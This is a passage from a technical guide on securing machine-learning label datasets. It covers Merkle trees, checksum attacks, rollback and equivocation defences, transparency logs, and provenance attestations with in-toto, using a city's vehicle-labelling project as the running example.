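
Now an attacker changes record 3 from "truck" to "car":

| Part of the tree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 | 33 | 31 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 68 | 62 |
| Records 1 to 4 | 78 | 24 |
| Root | 57 | 95 |

The other 11 values stay the same, but the root no longer matches the signed value of 57. An attacker could easily find other changes that bring the toy root back to 57, because it has only 100 possible values, but doing the same with SHA-256 would require finding a collision.

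To show that the original record 3 belongs under the root, the city needs to supply only an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the neighbours on the way up: 41 on the right, then 22 on the left, then 47 on the right. A user with the record, the proof and the signed root calculates 33 and 41 → 68, then 22 and 68 → 78, then 78 and 47 → 57. If the user starts from the altered value of 31, the same proof leads to 95.

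### A million labels under one signature

Each level of the tree halves the number of values, and $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$, so a tree over the city's 1,000,000 final labels has 20 levels above the records. An inclusion proof therefore contains at most 20 digests:

$$20\times 32\text{ bytes}=640\text{ bytes}$$

Doubling the dataset would add one digest. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a proposal from Germany's information security agency, writes the check as a chain. Let $a_0$ be the record's digest and $b_0,b_1,\dots$ the digests in the proof. Each step hashes the current value with its neighbour,

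$$a_{i+1}=H(a_i\,\|\,b_i)$$

with the two inputs in the other order when the neighbour is on the left. The user accepts the record if the last value equals the root and the signature on the root is valid.

The tree must hash records and inner nodes differently. An inner node's input is two 32-byte digests, or 64 bytes, the same length as each of the city's labels. If the tree hashed both in the same way, an attacker could present an inner node's input as a label, with a proof one step shorter than usual, and the check would pass. Those bytes would look like garbage in a CSV file, but a program that expected binary records might accept them. A dishonest vendor could also submit a "record" made of the digests of two hidden records, and later claim that the city had signed both.

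The usual remedy is a different first byte for each kind of input:

$$\text{leaf}=H(0\,\|\,R),\qquad \text{inner node}=H(1\,\|\,L\,\|\,R')$$

where $R$ is a record and $L$ and $R'$ are the digests of the two children. Leaves often contain more than the record. *MerkleSpeech* (2026), a scheme for signing speech recordings in short pieces, starts each leaf with a fixed tag and includes the recording's identifier and the number of the piece. *OVIG* (2026), which lets outsiders check a training run, hashes each element's position together with its content, so that two equal records in different places have different leaves.

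Positions also prevent an attack that is possible when a level has an odd number of nodes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which proposes a Merkle tree as a record of the documents used in training, pairs the last node of such a level with a copy of itself. If the leaves don't contain positions, the three records A, B, C have the same root as the four records A, B, C, C. In the city's tree, the first odd level has 15,625 nodes, each covering 64 labels. An attacker could append copies of the last 64 labels without changing the root. By also using the odd levels higher up, the attacker could add 48,576 copies in total, all from the last 16,960 labels. The paper's claim that the root binds the trainer to "the exact dataset used" would then be false. Bitcoin builds its trees in the same way, and its developers fixed a vulnerability of this kind in 2012. Signing the number of records with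 the root also prevents the attack, as does moving the unpaired node up to the next level without copying it.

One signature on the root of a Merkle tree can replace a million separate signatures. At 64 bytes each, a million Ed25519 signatures would take up as much space as the labels, and the city would have to check them all. With a tree, a job that has the whole dataset computes about two million hashes and checks one signature.

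The same method works for small batches. If annotator 17 labels 500 clips in a day, the signing program can build a tree over the 500 records and sign its root once. Verifying a record requires the root, the shared signature and a proof of at most nine digests (288 bytes). This saves signing operations but not necessarily storage, because the proof alone is longer than an Ed25519 signature.

The city's signature on a root doesn't show who made each record. Annotators therefore have to sign their own records or daily batches, which the city can then place under its root.

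### Records that disappear before the root

An inclusion proof shows that one record is under the root, but not whether other records are missing. If the administrator deletes 5,000 truck labels before the city builds the tree, the root commits to the remaining 995,000 labels, and each has a valid proof. Berghoff similarly warns that the whole method can show which data a training run used, but not that those data were free of manipulation.

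Checking for missing records therefore always depends on an earlier list or count, and an attacker who also controls that list or count can change it to match the incomplete data. Three kinds of earlier evidence help detect missing labels.

*Counts per class* take the least work. Suppose the platform signs a daily total for each class as the labels come in. When the city later builds the tree, it finds 22,000 trucks, but the daily totals add up to 27,000. A count made after the deletion would match the smaller set and reveal nothing. The deletion also lowers the share of trucks from 2.7% to 2.2%. In a random sample of a million clips, chance alone would move that share by only about 0.02 percentage points, so one of the distribution alerts that Dahme recommends could detect the fall even without daily totals, unless traffic normally varies that much from month to month. An attacker can defeat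 the count by replacing the deleted trucks with copies of other trucks, but a check for repeated clip identifiers would reveal the copies.

Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) apply counting to training in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*. Their manifest includes counters that limit how much of each kind of data a pass through the dataset may use, and a cryptographic proof shows that the run stayed within the limits. They report no violations in their experiments, but computing the proof took 17 to 31 seconds per training step.

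*Sequence numbers* show where a record is missing. Annotator 17's program numbers the records in order and signs the number as part of each record. If someone deletes record 812, the numbers jump from 811 to 813. Deleting the last 50 records leaves no gap, so the program also has to sign a closing statement with the final number. Annotators can still leave out their own judgements, because a judgement they never file gets no number.

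*Assigned-task lists* cover that case. Before the work starts, the city signs a list of all 1,000,000 clips with the three annotators assigned to each. Afterwards, each of the 3,000,000 assignments must have exactly one signed record, or a signed statement that the annotator skipped the clip. This check exposes deleted records, which leave an assignment with neither, and copied records, which leave an assignment with two. The list also has to allow for legitimate removals. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, dropped items on which the annotators disagreed too much. A team that does this should keep the records and log each removal with a reason, or nobody will be able to distinguish filtering from an attack. The list still can't reveal a recording that was deleted before the city drew up the list.

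With a signed task list, an outside auditor can look for missing labels without receiving the whole dataset. The auditor picks clips at random from the list and asks the city for each one's label and inclusion proof. The city can't produce a valid proof for a clip that is not under the root. Berghoff calculates the risk for a similar spot check, in which a verifier repeats randomly chosen parts of a training run. If $a$ of $m$ parts are false and the verifier checks $v$ of them, the chance of missing them all is about

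$$\left(1-\frac{a}{m}\right)^v$$

For the city, $m$ is 1,000,000 clips and $a$ is the 5,000 missing trucks. With 1,000 checks, which need at most 640 KB of proofs, the auditor has a 0.7% chance of failing to detect the deletion. If only 48 labels are missing, that chance rises to 95%. The city has to compare the full lists to find a small targeted deletion.

### Digests that ignore the order of records

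Reordering the records changes their Merkle root. This is useful if order matters, but a problem when several programs store the same records and return them in different orders. One solution is to sort the records by clip identifier before hashing. Another, which Sentry uses, is to combine the records' separate digests with an operation whose result doesn't depend on their order. With this method, adding a record later also takes little computation.

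The nanopublication servers use the second method. According to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing*, each server keeps its records in lists and gives every entry a checksum, the XOR of the digests of all the entries so far. XOR compares two values bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. The paper states that equal checksums "always imply" the same set of entries.

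An attacker can defeat a checksum made by XORing record digests. Any value XORed with itself gives zero, so adding the same record twice leaves the checksum unchanged. Even if duplicates are rejected, an attacker can still hide deletions. Suppose that digests had only three bits and that deleting some truck records changed the checksum by 101. If one car record has the digest 100 and another has 001, deleting both changes the checksum by 101 again and restores its original value.

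With real digests, the attacker needs more car records but not much more effort. Bellare and Micciancio (1997), in *A New Paradigm for Collision-Free Hashing*, showed how to find them. Their attack goes as follows for digests of $k$ bits:

1. The attacker prepares $n$ records in two versions each, for example with and without a full stop in the comment field, and hashes all $2n$ versions.
2. For each record, the attacker introduces an unknown that is 0 for the first version and 1 for the second.
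3. Each bit of the checksum gives one equation, because XOR is simply addition in which $1+1=0$. The attacker has $k$ equations and $n$ unknowns.
4. The attacker solves them by Gaussian elimination, the ordinary school method for linear equations, and so learns which version of each record to use.

A solution exists with probability at least $1-2^k/2^n$. For SHA-256, where $k=256$, this bound is one half with 257 records and more than 99.9% with 266. The method can reach any checksum the attacker wants, and a laptop can solve the equations in well under a second. The attack works even if each record's position is hashed along with its content, as in Bellare and Micciancio's version of the function.

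The administrator who wants to delete 5,000 truck records can hide the deletion from the XOR checksum by also deleting some car records, without needing two versions of any record. The administrator can keep or delete each of 266 car records, and solving the equations identifies about 128 whose deletion restores the dataset's original checksum. A signed count would reveal that about 5,128 records are missing. To pass that check as well, the attacker would have to keep the number of records constant by choosing between two versions of each record, and a dishonest vendor with a signing key could make both.

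Servers on the nanopublication network use the checksum only to detect when their copies of a list have diverged and to resume copying after an interruption. Each entry has a position in the list, so a plain deletion would be detectable. Servers also verify each record's digest and signature separately, so a forged record would fail even if the checksum matched. A 256-bit XOR is extremely reliable at detecting accidental differences, but a malicious publisher could create two sets of validly signed records with the same count and checksum and send them to different servers, which would then wrongly treat their lists as identical. A project that signed such a checksum as its commitment to a label set would be much more vulnerable.

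XOR is safe if the hash function depends on a secret key, because the attacker can't compute the digests that go into the equations. But then only holders of the key can check the result. For a public check, Bellare and Micciancio replaced XOR with other operations, such as multiplication or addition modulo a large number. One of their functions, LtHash, is the lattice hash that Sentry uses in a shortened form. They proved that finding a collision is as hard as a well-studied lattice problem, assuming the underlying hash function behaves like a random one.

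Facebook's *Open-sourcing homomorphic hashing to secure update propagation* (2019) describes a version in practical use, which keeps the full 2 KB sum of 16-bit numbers and hashes each database row together with its index. If the city corrects label 417 from "truck" to "car", it can update the digest of the whole set $D$ without reading the other 999,999 labels:

$$\mathrm{LtHash}(D')=\mathrm{LtHash}(D)-\mathrm{LtHash}(417,\text{truck})+\mathrm{LtHash}(417,\text{car})$$

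The city then signs the new digest. Facebook adopted this method for a system that sends configuration changes to many machines. Many of them receive the changes from other machines rather than from the source. If the source signed every update, a machine that had missed 1,000 updates would have to check 1,000 signatures. With LtHash, the machine applies all the updates and checks one signature. A Merkle tree also allows quick updates, but each machine has to keep the whole tree in memory.

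LtHash is secure for sets, in which no record occurs twice. Docs.rs' *lthash-rs 1.0.1*, the documentation of a Rust implementation, warns that adding the same input $2^{16}$ times produces a collision, because every number in the sum returns to its original value. An attacker could therefore add 65,536 copies of one car label to the city's dataset without changing its digest. The documentation suggests including a unique index in each input. The verifier must also reject repeated indexes, since an attacker can copy the index along with the label.

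For a dataset that the city releases once and seldom changes, sorting the labels and building a Merkle tree is simpler than using LtHash. A Merkle tree also provides inclusion proofs for single labels, which LtHash does not.

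## Timestamps, logs and outdated label sets

A signed Merkle root fixes the contents of one version of a label set, but it can't show whether the city has since published a newer one. Suppose the city signs version 2 of its final labels in March. In June its reviewers find 2,000 buses labelled "truck", correct them and sign version 3. An attacker who controls a download mirror keeps serving version 2, with its manifest and all 1,000 shards. The training job's checks all pass, because the signature is valid, every shard matches its digest and every label belongs under the signed root. The job then trains on the 2,000 wrong labels, about 7% of the 27,000 truck labels in version 2.

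This attack is a *rollback*. The attacker doesn't need a private key or change any bytes, but can choose only among versions that the city once signed. Checking version 2 on its own can't show whether it is current, because its signature was made in March and can't cover what happened in June.

*Equivocation* means showing different parties different versions, each validly signed. Suppose the city signs two label sets, calls both version 3, and sends the auditor the one with the 2,000 corrections and the training team the one without. This requires the signing key, so the attacker is either the publisher or someone who has stolen the key. If the auditor and the team compare the 32-byte digests of their manifests, they will discover the difference, and the two signatures will prove the equivocation. Such a comparison is much harder to arrange among hundreds of users who don't know each other.

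### Version numbers and expiry dates

Software updates have the same problem, since an attacker may want a computer to install an old program with a known flaw. Under The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, a rollback means installing something older than what the user's program already knew to be available. The city could adopt TUF's approach as follows:

1. It puts a version number $v$ and an expiry time $t_{\text{exp}}$ in the manifest before signing it.
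2. The training job stores the highest version number it has ever accepted, $v_{\max}$.
3. The job accepts a manifest only if the signature is valid and
$$v\ge v_{\max}\quad\text{and}\quad t_{\text{now}}<t_{\text{exp}}$$
4. The city signs a new manifest every week with a later expiry time, even if no label has changed.

A machine that has already loaded version 3 rejects version 2 immediately. A new machine has no stored $v_{\max}$, and rented cloud machines are new every time, so the job should read $v_{\max}$ from the code repository. Otherwise, only the expiry time protects a new machine. If the last manifest for version 2 expires on 7 June, an attacker can serve it to new machines until then. After that, the job stops with an error. The attacker has still prevented the update, but the team knows that something is wrong, which is as much as TUF guarantees.

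According to Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, these regular renewals, or "heartbeats", are TUF's most controversial part and address a fairly narrow threat. They also require the city to use a signing key every week for labels that may change only twice a year. A team that releases a dataset once, to accompany a paper, can reasonably leave out heartbeats.

A thief who has the signing key for an hour can sign a manifest numbered 999,999,999, and every job that accepts it will then reject the city's real version 4 as a rollback. The Update Framework calls this a *fast-forward attack*. To recover, the city has to replace the key and tell every user to reset the stored number. Version numbers don't have to be consecutive. IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021), a draft for device software, allows the number to be the time in UTC, so that several offices can issue manifests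 without agreeing on a counter.

### Linking each manifest to the previous one

The city can also put the digest of manifest 2 inside manifest 3, and the digest of manifest 1 inside manifest 2. Anyone with a genuine manifest 3 can then fetch the older ones and confirm that nobody has rewritten them.

The links point only backwards, so a user who receives version 2 learns nothing about version 3. They also don't prevent equivocation, because two different versions numbered 3 can both contain the digest of the same version 2. They do make equivocation harder to sustain. Version 4 can link to only one of the two, so the city has to maintain two separate histories for as long as it wants to hide the split.

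*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* applies the same idea to a record of a training run. Each entry lists the documents used in a step, and its hash covers the hash before it:

$$h_t=\text{SHA-256}(h_{t-1}\,\|\,\text{entry}_t)$$

Changing one entry invalidates every later hash. But whoever keeps the record can recompute those hashes in moments, so the final hash gives protection only if somebody else holds a copy of it. The paper leaves publishing the final hash on a blockchain to future work. The dataset root in this record also covers only the documents' identifiers, so editing a label would not change it.

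### Trusted timestamps

A signer can write any date into a record. A *trusted timestamp* comes from a third party instead. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, set out by Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*:

1. The city hashes its signed manifest and sends the digest to a time-stamping authority, together with a random number.
2. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, and signs the result.
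3. The city checks the authority's signature and confirms that the reply contains its own digest and random number. The random number rules out an old reply sent again.

The authority never sees the manifest. Its token shows that the data existed by the stated time $T$, give or take the clock's accuracy $a$. In general, the order of two tokens is certain only if

$$|T_2-T_1|>a_1+a_2$$

If two timestamp tokens are each accurate to within one second, their order is certain when their times are three seconds apart, but not when they are only one second apart. A token doesn't show how long a file existed before it was stamped, because anyone can have a ten-year-old file stamped today.

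Timestamps are most useful after a key leaks. Suppose a thief steals annotator 17's key in June and can backdate forged records. If the city had each day's signatures timestamped as they arrived, it can keep those with timestamps from before the theft and reject the rest. Adams and colleagues give a similar example with revoked certificates, and Pinkas (2003) wrote *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities* mainly to cover this case.

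Timestamps do little against the two attacks in this section. The March token for version 2 is still valid in July. An authority will also stamp both versions numbered 3, because the protocol forbids it to examine the digests except to check their length.

### Transparency logs

In 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) recount in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that this led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs where website owners can find wrongly issued certificates. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling specify an experimental version of the protocol, RFC 9162, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* and note that the same mechanism could log any kind of data.

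In the city's log, each entry would be a signed manifest. The log's operator builds a Merkle tree over the entries and regularly signs a *tree head*, which contains the number of entries, the root and the time. The operator can supply inclusion proofs for single manifests, and also a *consistency proof*, which shows that a later tree contains every entry of an earlier one, unchanged and in the same order.

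The toy tree from the previous section shows how this works. Treat its eight records as log entries, and suppose that a user saved the root when there were only six. That root combined 78, the value for entries 1 to 4, with 23, the value for entries 5 and 6. Since $3\times78+9\times23=441$, it was 41. The log now has eight entries and the root 57. The operator sends the user the values 78, 23 and 42, and the user makes two calculations:

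- Old root: 78 and 23 → 41.
- New root: 23 and 42 → 47, then 78 and 47 → 57.

Both calculations give the right result from the same 78 and 23, so the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had altered entry 3 from "truck" to "car", the value for entries 1 to 4 would be 24, and the first calculation would give 79. In a real log with a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests, or 672 bytes.

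A log accepts bad entries as well as good ones. It can contain both versions numbered 3, each with a valid inclusion proof, so somebody has to read the entries. Laurie and colleagues call a program that does this a *monitor*. It fetches every new entry, checks that the entries produce the signed root, and reports the ones its owner cares about. The auditor's monitor would find the two manifests numbered 3. The city's own monitor would find any version 4 that the city never published, which would mean a thief has the city's key.

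A user also learns which version is current by reading the entries. An inclusion proof for version 2 is still valid after the city logs version 3, so the training job needs a recent tree head and all the city's entries up to that point, or a trusted monitor that reports them. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose logging signatures on models so that users know they are "seeing the same version as everyone else", but this works only if somebody looks for duplicates. In their tests, a user could check a signature and its log entry offline in about 6 milliseconds, but an offline check can't discover a newer version.

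A log may also delay adding a manifest, returning a signed promise to include it within a fixed time limit. It may serve a tree head as old as that limit, too. Laurie and colleagues calculate that a bad entry can therefore be in use for twice the limit before anyone can find it, or two days if the limit is one day.

### Witnesses

The operator of a log can equivocate too, by keeping two trees and showing one to the auditor and the other to the training team. Each tree is consistent with its own earlier versions, so every proof passes. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. Users could catch the operator by comparing tree heads, which is called *gossip*, but RFC 9162 doesn't define how to do it.

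Some newer logs use *witnesses* for this. A witness is an independent organisation that stores the last tree head it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. The training job accepts a tree head only if at least $k$ of $n$ known witnesses have signed it.

To show two conflicting trees, the operator needs $k$ of the $n$ witnesses to sign each one. That is $2k$ signatures from $n$ witnesses, so at least $2k-n$ witnesses must sign both trees, which an honest witness never does. With five witnesses and a threshold of three, one dishonest witness can be enough. With a threshold of four, the operator needs three dishonest witnesses, but nobody can verify a new tree head while two witnesses are offline.

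### Corrections that keep the old label

When reviewers correct one clip, the city could simply overwrite the old record. But then nobody could explain why a model trained in April confused buses with trucks. It is better to keep the old record and add a signed one that replaces it (other fields omitted):

```
{"annotator":"reviewer-4",
 "item":"sha256:9c40...",
 "label":"bus",
 "supersedes":"sha256:71d2..."}
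```

The last field contains the digest of the old record. A retraction has the same form but no new label, much like atproto's withdrawn labels and nanopublication retractions. An auditor can then work out what the label was on any date. The project has to define who may replace whose records, or any annotator with a valid key could retract everyone else's.

The current label now depends on which records the verifier has:

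| Records the verifier has | Current label |
|---|---|
| A: "truck" | truck |
| A, and B, which replaces A with "bus" | bus |
| A, B, and C, which retracts B | truck, or none, depending on the project's rule |

Every signature is valid in all three rows. An attacker who hides B rolls back the label of a single clip, and an attacker who hides C restores a judgement that its reviewer withdrew. The verifier therefore can't calculate the current label without confirming that it has every correction and retraction.

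The city can handle this with a signed, sorted list of the digests of all superseded and retracted records, placed under a Merkle root. To show that record `71d2` is not on the list, the city supplies the two neighbouring entries, say `6fa0` and `7b13`, with their positions and inclusion proofs. If the list is properly sorted and the two entries are adjacent, `71d2` cannot be on it. Meiklejohn and colleagues use a related tree to prove that an item is absent from a training set. The list must also be current, so it needs a version number and an expiry time.

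### A blockchain as the log

A blockchain is also an append-only record, but many computers keep copies of it and follow a common procedure to agree on the next block of entries. On a large public chain, this procedure replaces both the log operator and the witnesses. An attacker can show two users conflicting histories only by controlling much of the network or all the computers through which one of the users reads the chain.

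Some chains also run small programs called smart contracts, which can enforce rules. A contract could refuse a second version 3 and store the number of the latest version, so that a user can look it up without reading the whole record. An ordinary log has no such rule unless its operator adds one. However, users pay a fee for each write to a public chain, and block timestamps are only approximate. If the city ran all the computers itself, its blockchain would be no more trustworthy than a log on its own server. Permanent entries in a log or a blockchain should hold digests instead of annotators' names, because someone may later have the right to get personal data erased.

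For one manifest every few months, the city could use either. The defences differ mainly in whom the training team has to trust:

| Defence | The team relies on | Attack if this fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | A stored record of the highest version | A machine without it accepts version 2 |
| Expiry time | The machine's clock | An attacker who sets the clock back can serve version 2 indefinitely |
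| Link to previous manifest | A genuine copy of the latest manifest | The attacker presents a shorter history |
| Trusted timestamp | The authority's clock, key and honesty | A thief's records get tokens from before the theft |
| Transparency log | An operator with only one tree, and active monitors | Conflicting versions go unnoticed |
| Log with witnesses | Fewer than $2k-n$ dishonest witnesses, and active monitors | Conflicting versions go unnoticed |
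| Public blockchain | Honest control of most of the network, and an honest connection to it | A false or outdated history |

### MM-Food-100K and its public ledger

*MM-Food-100K* (Dong, Muraoka and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset whose contributions leave a record on a public blockchain. It has 100,000 food photographs, annotated with the dish, ingredients, portion sizes and calories. They come from about 1.2 million that more than 87,000 contributors supplied in six weeks, through a campaign by the data project Codatta and Binance Wallet, a cryptocurrency app. People provided some of the annotations, and a model predicted the others.

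Codatta records an event whenever somebody submits, annotates, checks or uses an item, and links the event to the contributor's cryptocurrency wallet. It keeps these events in its own records, off the blockchain, and periodically publishes a short cryptographic commitment to a batch of them. It stores the images, evidence screenshots and review notes elsewhere, encrypted and under access control, and leaves digests, version identifiers and credits visible. Codatta plans to add community governance and payments through smart contracts.

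An outsider with a record, its inclusion proof and the commitment on the chain could verify that the record links a wallet to a digest and was written no later than the time its batch went on the chain. This is narrower than the claim by Dong and colleagues that "anyone can verify who contributed what and when". One person can have several wallets, and a digest is informative only to someone who also has the file. The event could have happened, or Codatta could have written the record, at any point before the batch went on the chain.

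The ledger can't show that Codatta recorded every event. Contributors can look for their own submissions and complain if one is missing. Missing sales are harder for them to notice, because they don't witness the sales on which their promised royalties depend. The ledger also can't show that a label is correct, such as one that says a plate of noodles has 400 calories.

In practice an outsider may not be able to do even that. The paper doesn't name the blockchain or give an address on it, and it doesn't specify how to compute a commitment or check a proof. Its list of fields for a public record includes a link to the image but no digest, wallet or proof, though the list is incomplete. Its experiments test whether the data improve calorie estimates but don't test the ledger.

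The authors have a commercial interest in these claims. They work at Codatta and Kite AI, and the project reserves 90% of the collection for commercial customers. Contributors received nothing up front, only a possible share of later revenue, so the scheme depends on their confidence in the records.

### Committing to labels before the results are known

The time of a commitment matters most when its maker has something to gain from changing the labels. Suppose the city tests its model on 10,000 clips and the model gets 8,700 right. The city then changes the labels on 500 of the remaining clips to match the model's answers, which raises the score from 87% to 92%. After making these changes, it builds a Merkle tree, signs the root and has it timestamped. Every later check passes, because the commitment fixes the labels only from that day on.

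If the city had published the stamped root before running the test, the 500 changes would have produced a different root. Similarly, if a root for training labels is published on 1 June, the day before training starts, any labels that match it in September must have existed before training began. This takes little time even at a large scale. Meiklejohn and colleagues committed to 100 million entries in 96 seconds.

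Test labels usually have to stay secret until the test is over, and a plain hash doesn't hide them. There are only six vehicle types, so anyone who knows the rest of a record $R$ can hash all six possibilities and see which one matches. The city should therefore add a secret random value $r$, publish

$$c=\text{SHA-256}(R\,\|\,r)$$

and reveal $R$ and $r$ afterwards. A 32-byte $r$ makes guessing hopeless.

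A dishonest city could still commit to 20 sets of test labels in advance and reveal only the one that gives the best score. A time-stamping authority would stamp all 20 without telling anyone. To prevent this, the city has to announce a single commitment before the test, for example as the only entry under the test's name in a public log.

Even an early commitment doesn't prove that the training run used the committed labels, as Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge. The city could publish the root of version 3 on 1 June and train on version 2 the next day.

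## Provenance from raw annotations to the trained model

A timestamped Merkle root commits the city to the labels it published, but it doesn't show how the city derived them from its annotators' judgements. *Provenance* is the record of where a label came from and every step that produced or changed it.

Provenance and integrity can fail separately. A label file left on a server by a former employee may match its pinned digest even though nobody knows who made the labels. Another dataset may come with detailed documentation of its annotators and voting rules, but if an attacker edited the labels afterwards, the documentation no longer accurately describes how the current labels were produced.

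Histories also differ in how much a reader can check. A *written* history might be a README with the line "majority vote of three annotators", which anyone with write access can change. A *signed* history identifies who vouches for it, and later edits invalidate the signature, but the signer may have been mistaken or dishonest. A *recomputable* history includes everything a reader needs to repeat the step and compare the results.

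### Recomputing a majority vote

Three annotators sign records for the same clip. Two label it "truck" and one labels it "car". The aggregation script then writes "truck" into shard 417. No annotator signed that final label, although two signed opinions that agree with it. The final label is a new claim, and whoever ran the script is responsible for it.

That party can sign an *attestation*, a statement that a stated step turned stated inputs into stated outputs. For the city's vote it could look like this, with the digests shortened:

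```
{"step":"aggregate",
 "inputs":{"records":"sha256:82d1...",
           "tasks":"sha256:0be4...",
           "reviews":"sha256:6a90..."},
 "code":{"vote.py":"sha256:d3f7...",
         "container":"sha256:19ac..."},
 "parameters":{"votes":3,"rule":"majority",
               "three-way split":"use review"},
 "outputs":{"manifest":"sha256:c55e..."}}
```

The tasks file is the signed list of assignments, and the container is a packaged copy of the software the script ran on. A verifier checks the step by repeating it:

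1. The verifier checks the signature on the attestation.
2. The verifier fetches the inputs and the code and compares their digests with the listed ones.
3. The verifier checks the annotators' signatures and confirms that every assignment has its record.
4. The verifier runs `vote.py` in the same container with the same parameters.
5. The verifier compares the digest of the new manifest with `c55e...`.

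A laptop can count 3,000,000 votes in seconds. If the digests match, the stated code does turn those records into those labels, even if the signer is untrustworthy. The signature still identifies who chose the code and the inputs. Repeating the step can't show that the choice was sound. Somebody has to read the script to find a mistake such as turning "truck" into "car", because rerunning it produces the same wrong labels every time.

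A user checking only one clip needs much less data. A Merkle tree over 3,000,000 records has 22 levels, so inclusion proofs for the clip's three records take up 2,112 bytes. Proofs for the clip's final label and task list entry add at most 640 bytes each. With about 3.4 KB of proofs, the user can confirm that the records are genuine and count the votes by hand.

Random steps are harder to check. Suppose the script picks one of the three labels at random when the annotators all disagree. Recording the random seed makes the vote repeatable, but whoever chooses the seed can try different ones until the result suits them. An attacker who wants ten disputed clips all to come out as "car" needs to try about $3^{10}=59{,}049$ seeds, which a laptop can do easily. The attestation would still be accurate and the verifier's rerun would still match. To prevent this, the city can commit to the records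 before taking the seed from a public source of random numbers that nobody could have predicted.

If a reviewer settles the three-way splits by listening to the clips, a verifier can't reproduce those decisions by rerunning the script. Each decision should therefore be saved as its own signed record and used as an input to the vote, like the reviews file above. A verifier can then confirm that the script applied the reviewer's decisions, but not that the decisions were right.

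A closed model behind a web service is the worst case. Its provider may change the model without changing its name, and the same request may get different answers on the same day. The city can save and sign each request and response, but only the provider could vouch that a particular model gave the response. The city can get some evidence by resending a sample of the requests and measuring how well the new responses agree with the saved ones, as long as the provider still offers that model.

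### in-toto and its use for datasets

The open-source framework in-toto, which comes from software security, links together the steps that a label passes through. The project's owner signs a *layout* that lists the steps, the keys that may sign each one, and rules about which files pass from one to the next. Whoever carries out a step then signs a *link*, which records the digests of the files that went in and came out. For the city, the links would form this chain:

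```
export:     platform database        -> records 82d1...
aggregate:  records 82d1..., vote.py -> shards  c55e...
train:      shards c55e..., train.py -> model   f04b...
```

If a storage administrator edits the records after the export, their digest at the vote no longer matches their digest at export. If somebody skips the vote, its link is missing. A link can still be false, because a person with an authorised key can sign one for a program that never ran.

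in-toto also defines a general format for attestations, which pairs the name and digest of a file with any kind of statement about it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition for AI security, sorts such statements into three kinds. For the city, an integrity claim would be "shard 417 has this digest", a provenance claim would be the attestation for the vote, and a property claim might be "all three annotators agreed on 92% of clips". Each user decides whose claims to trust.

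The software that CoSAI recommends, OpenSSF's model-signing format, makes only the first kind and writes its list of digests as an in-toto statement. NVIDIA has used it to sign every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. CoSAI expects the approach to extend to datasets but reports no tests. It also advises producers to sign as early as possible, because an insider can tamper with a model between training and publication. For the same reason, the city should sign its shards when the script writes them rather than on release day.

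*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that examines data and models before they enter training or deployment, then allows, quarantines or blocks them. It is a position paper that plans an evaluation but reports no results. Its in-toto statements for a training run include the dataset's identifier, its version or digest, the sampling rule, the code and the settings, but the paper lists random seeds only as hashes. A verifier can't repeat a run from a hashed seed, and hashing doesn't hide a 32-bit seed from anyone willing to try every value.

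*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) presents a working prototype. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings, and the platform trains the model. It hashes the inputs and outputs, signs an in-toto link, and produces an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of everything that went into the model. Users can't run their own code on the platform, so they can't train on one dataset and have the platform sign for another. The tradeoff is less flexibility, since the platform supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow.

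Producing the bill of materials took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds on average. Training took 13 seconds for 5 passes over the data and 231 seconds for 100, so the overhead fell from 3% to 0.2%. The timing test varied the number of passes, so it doesn't show how long the platform would take to hash a terabyte of audio. Vandendriessche and colleagues also describe the main gap, which is that the platform accepts a poisoned dataset in a valid format because it doesn't evaluate the data.

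| | What exists | Measured cost | What it records about a dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Guidance, and a format in use for models | None reported | Digests of files |
| Tan and colleagues | A design | None reported | Version or digest, and sampling rule |
| Vandendriessche and colleagues | A prototype | About 0.4 seconds per training job | Digests of uploaded files |

None of these designs traces a label back to the people who made it. A project can do this with the same tools by putting the digest of a signed manifest in the training statement. The manifest links to the shards, the attestation for the vote links the shards to the annotation records, and a Merkle tree links to each record.

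### A provenance file for each medical annotation

*VIDS*, the standard for medical imaging datasets, starts with the raw annotations and gives each one a JSON file. The file can describe the annotator, the tool and the review, and state whether the work was manual, semi-automated or automated. Only the annotator and either a date or a tool are required, so a valid file may not state whether a person or a program drew the outline. *VIDS* deliberately requires little, on the theory that a buyer who sees a nearly empty file will ask for more detail.

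Many existing datasets have no such file. *VIDS* scores four well-known datasets on 22 points, five of which concern provenance: the annotator's identity and credentials, the tool, the date and the review.

| Dataset | Contents | Overall score | Provenance, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Brain scans with outlined tumours | 39% | 0.5 |
| Medical Segmentation Decathlon | Scans for ten outlining tasks | 30% | 0 |
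| LIDC-IDRI | Chest scans read by four radiologists | 27% | 1 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays with labels extracted from reports | 20% | 0 |

The overall scores are a poor guide to quality. The standard's developers chose the 22 points, which include a marker file and a folder layout like their own, so older datasets were bound to do badly. The provenance scores, which average 8% across the four datasets, are more informative because the five points are facts that any buyer might want.

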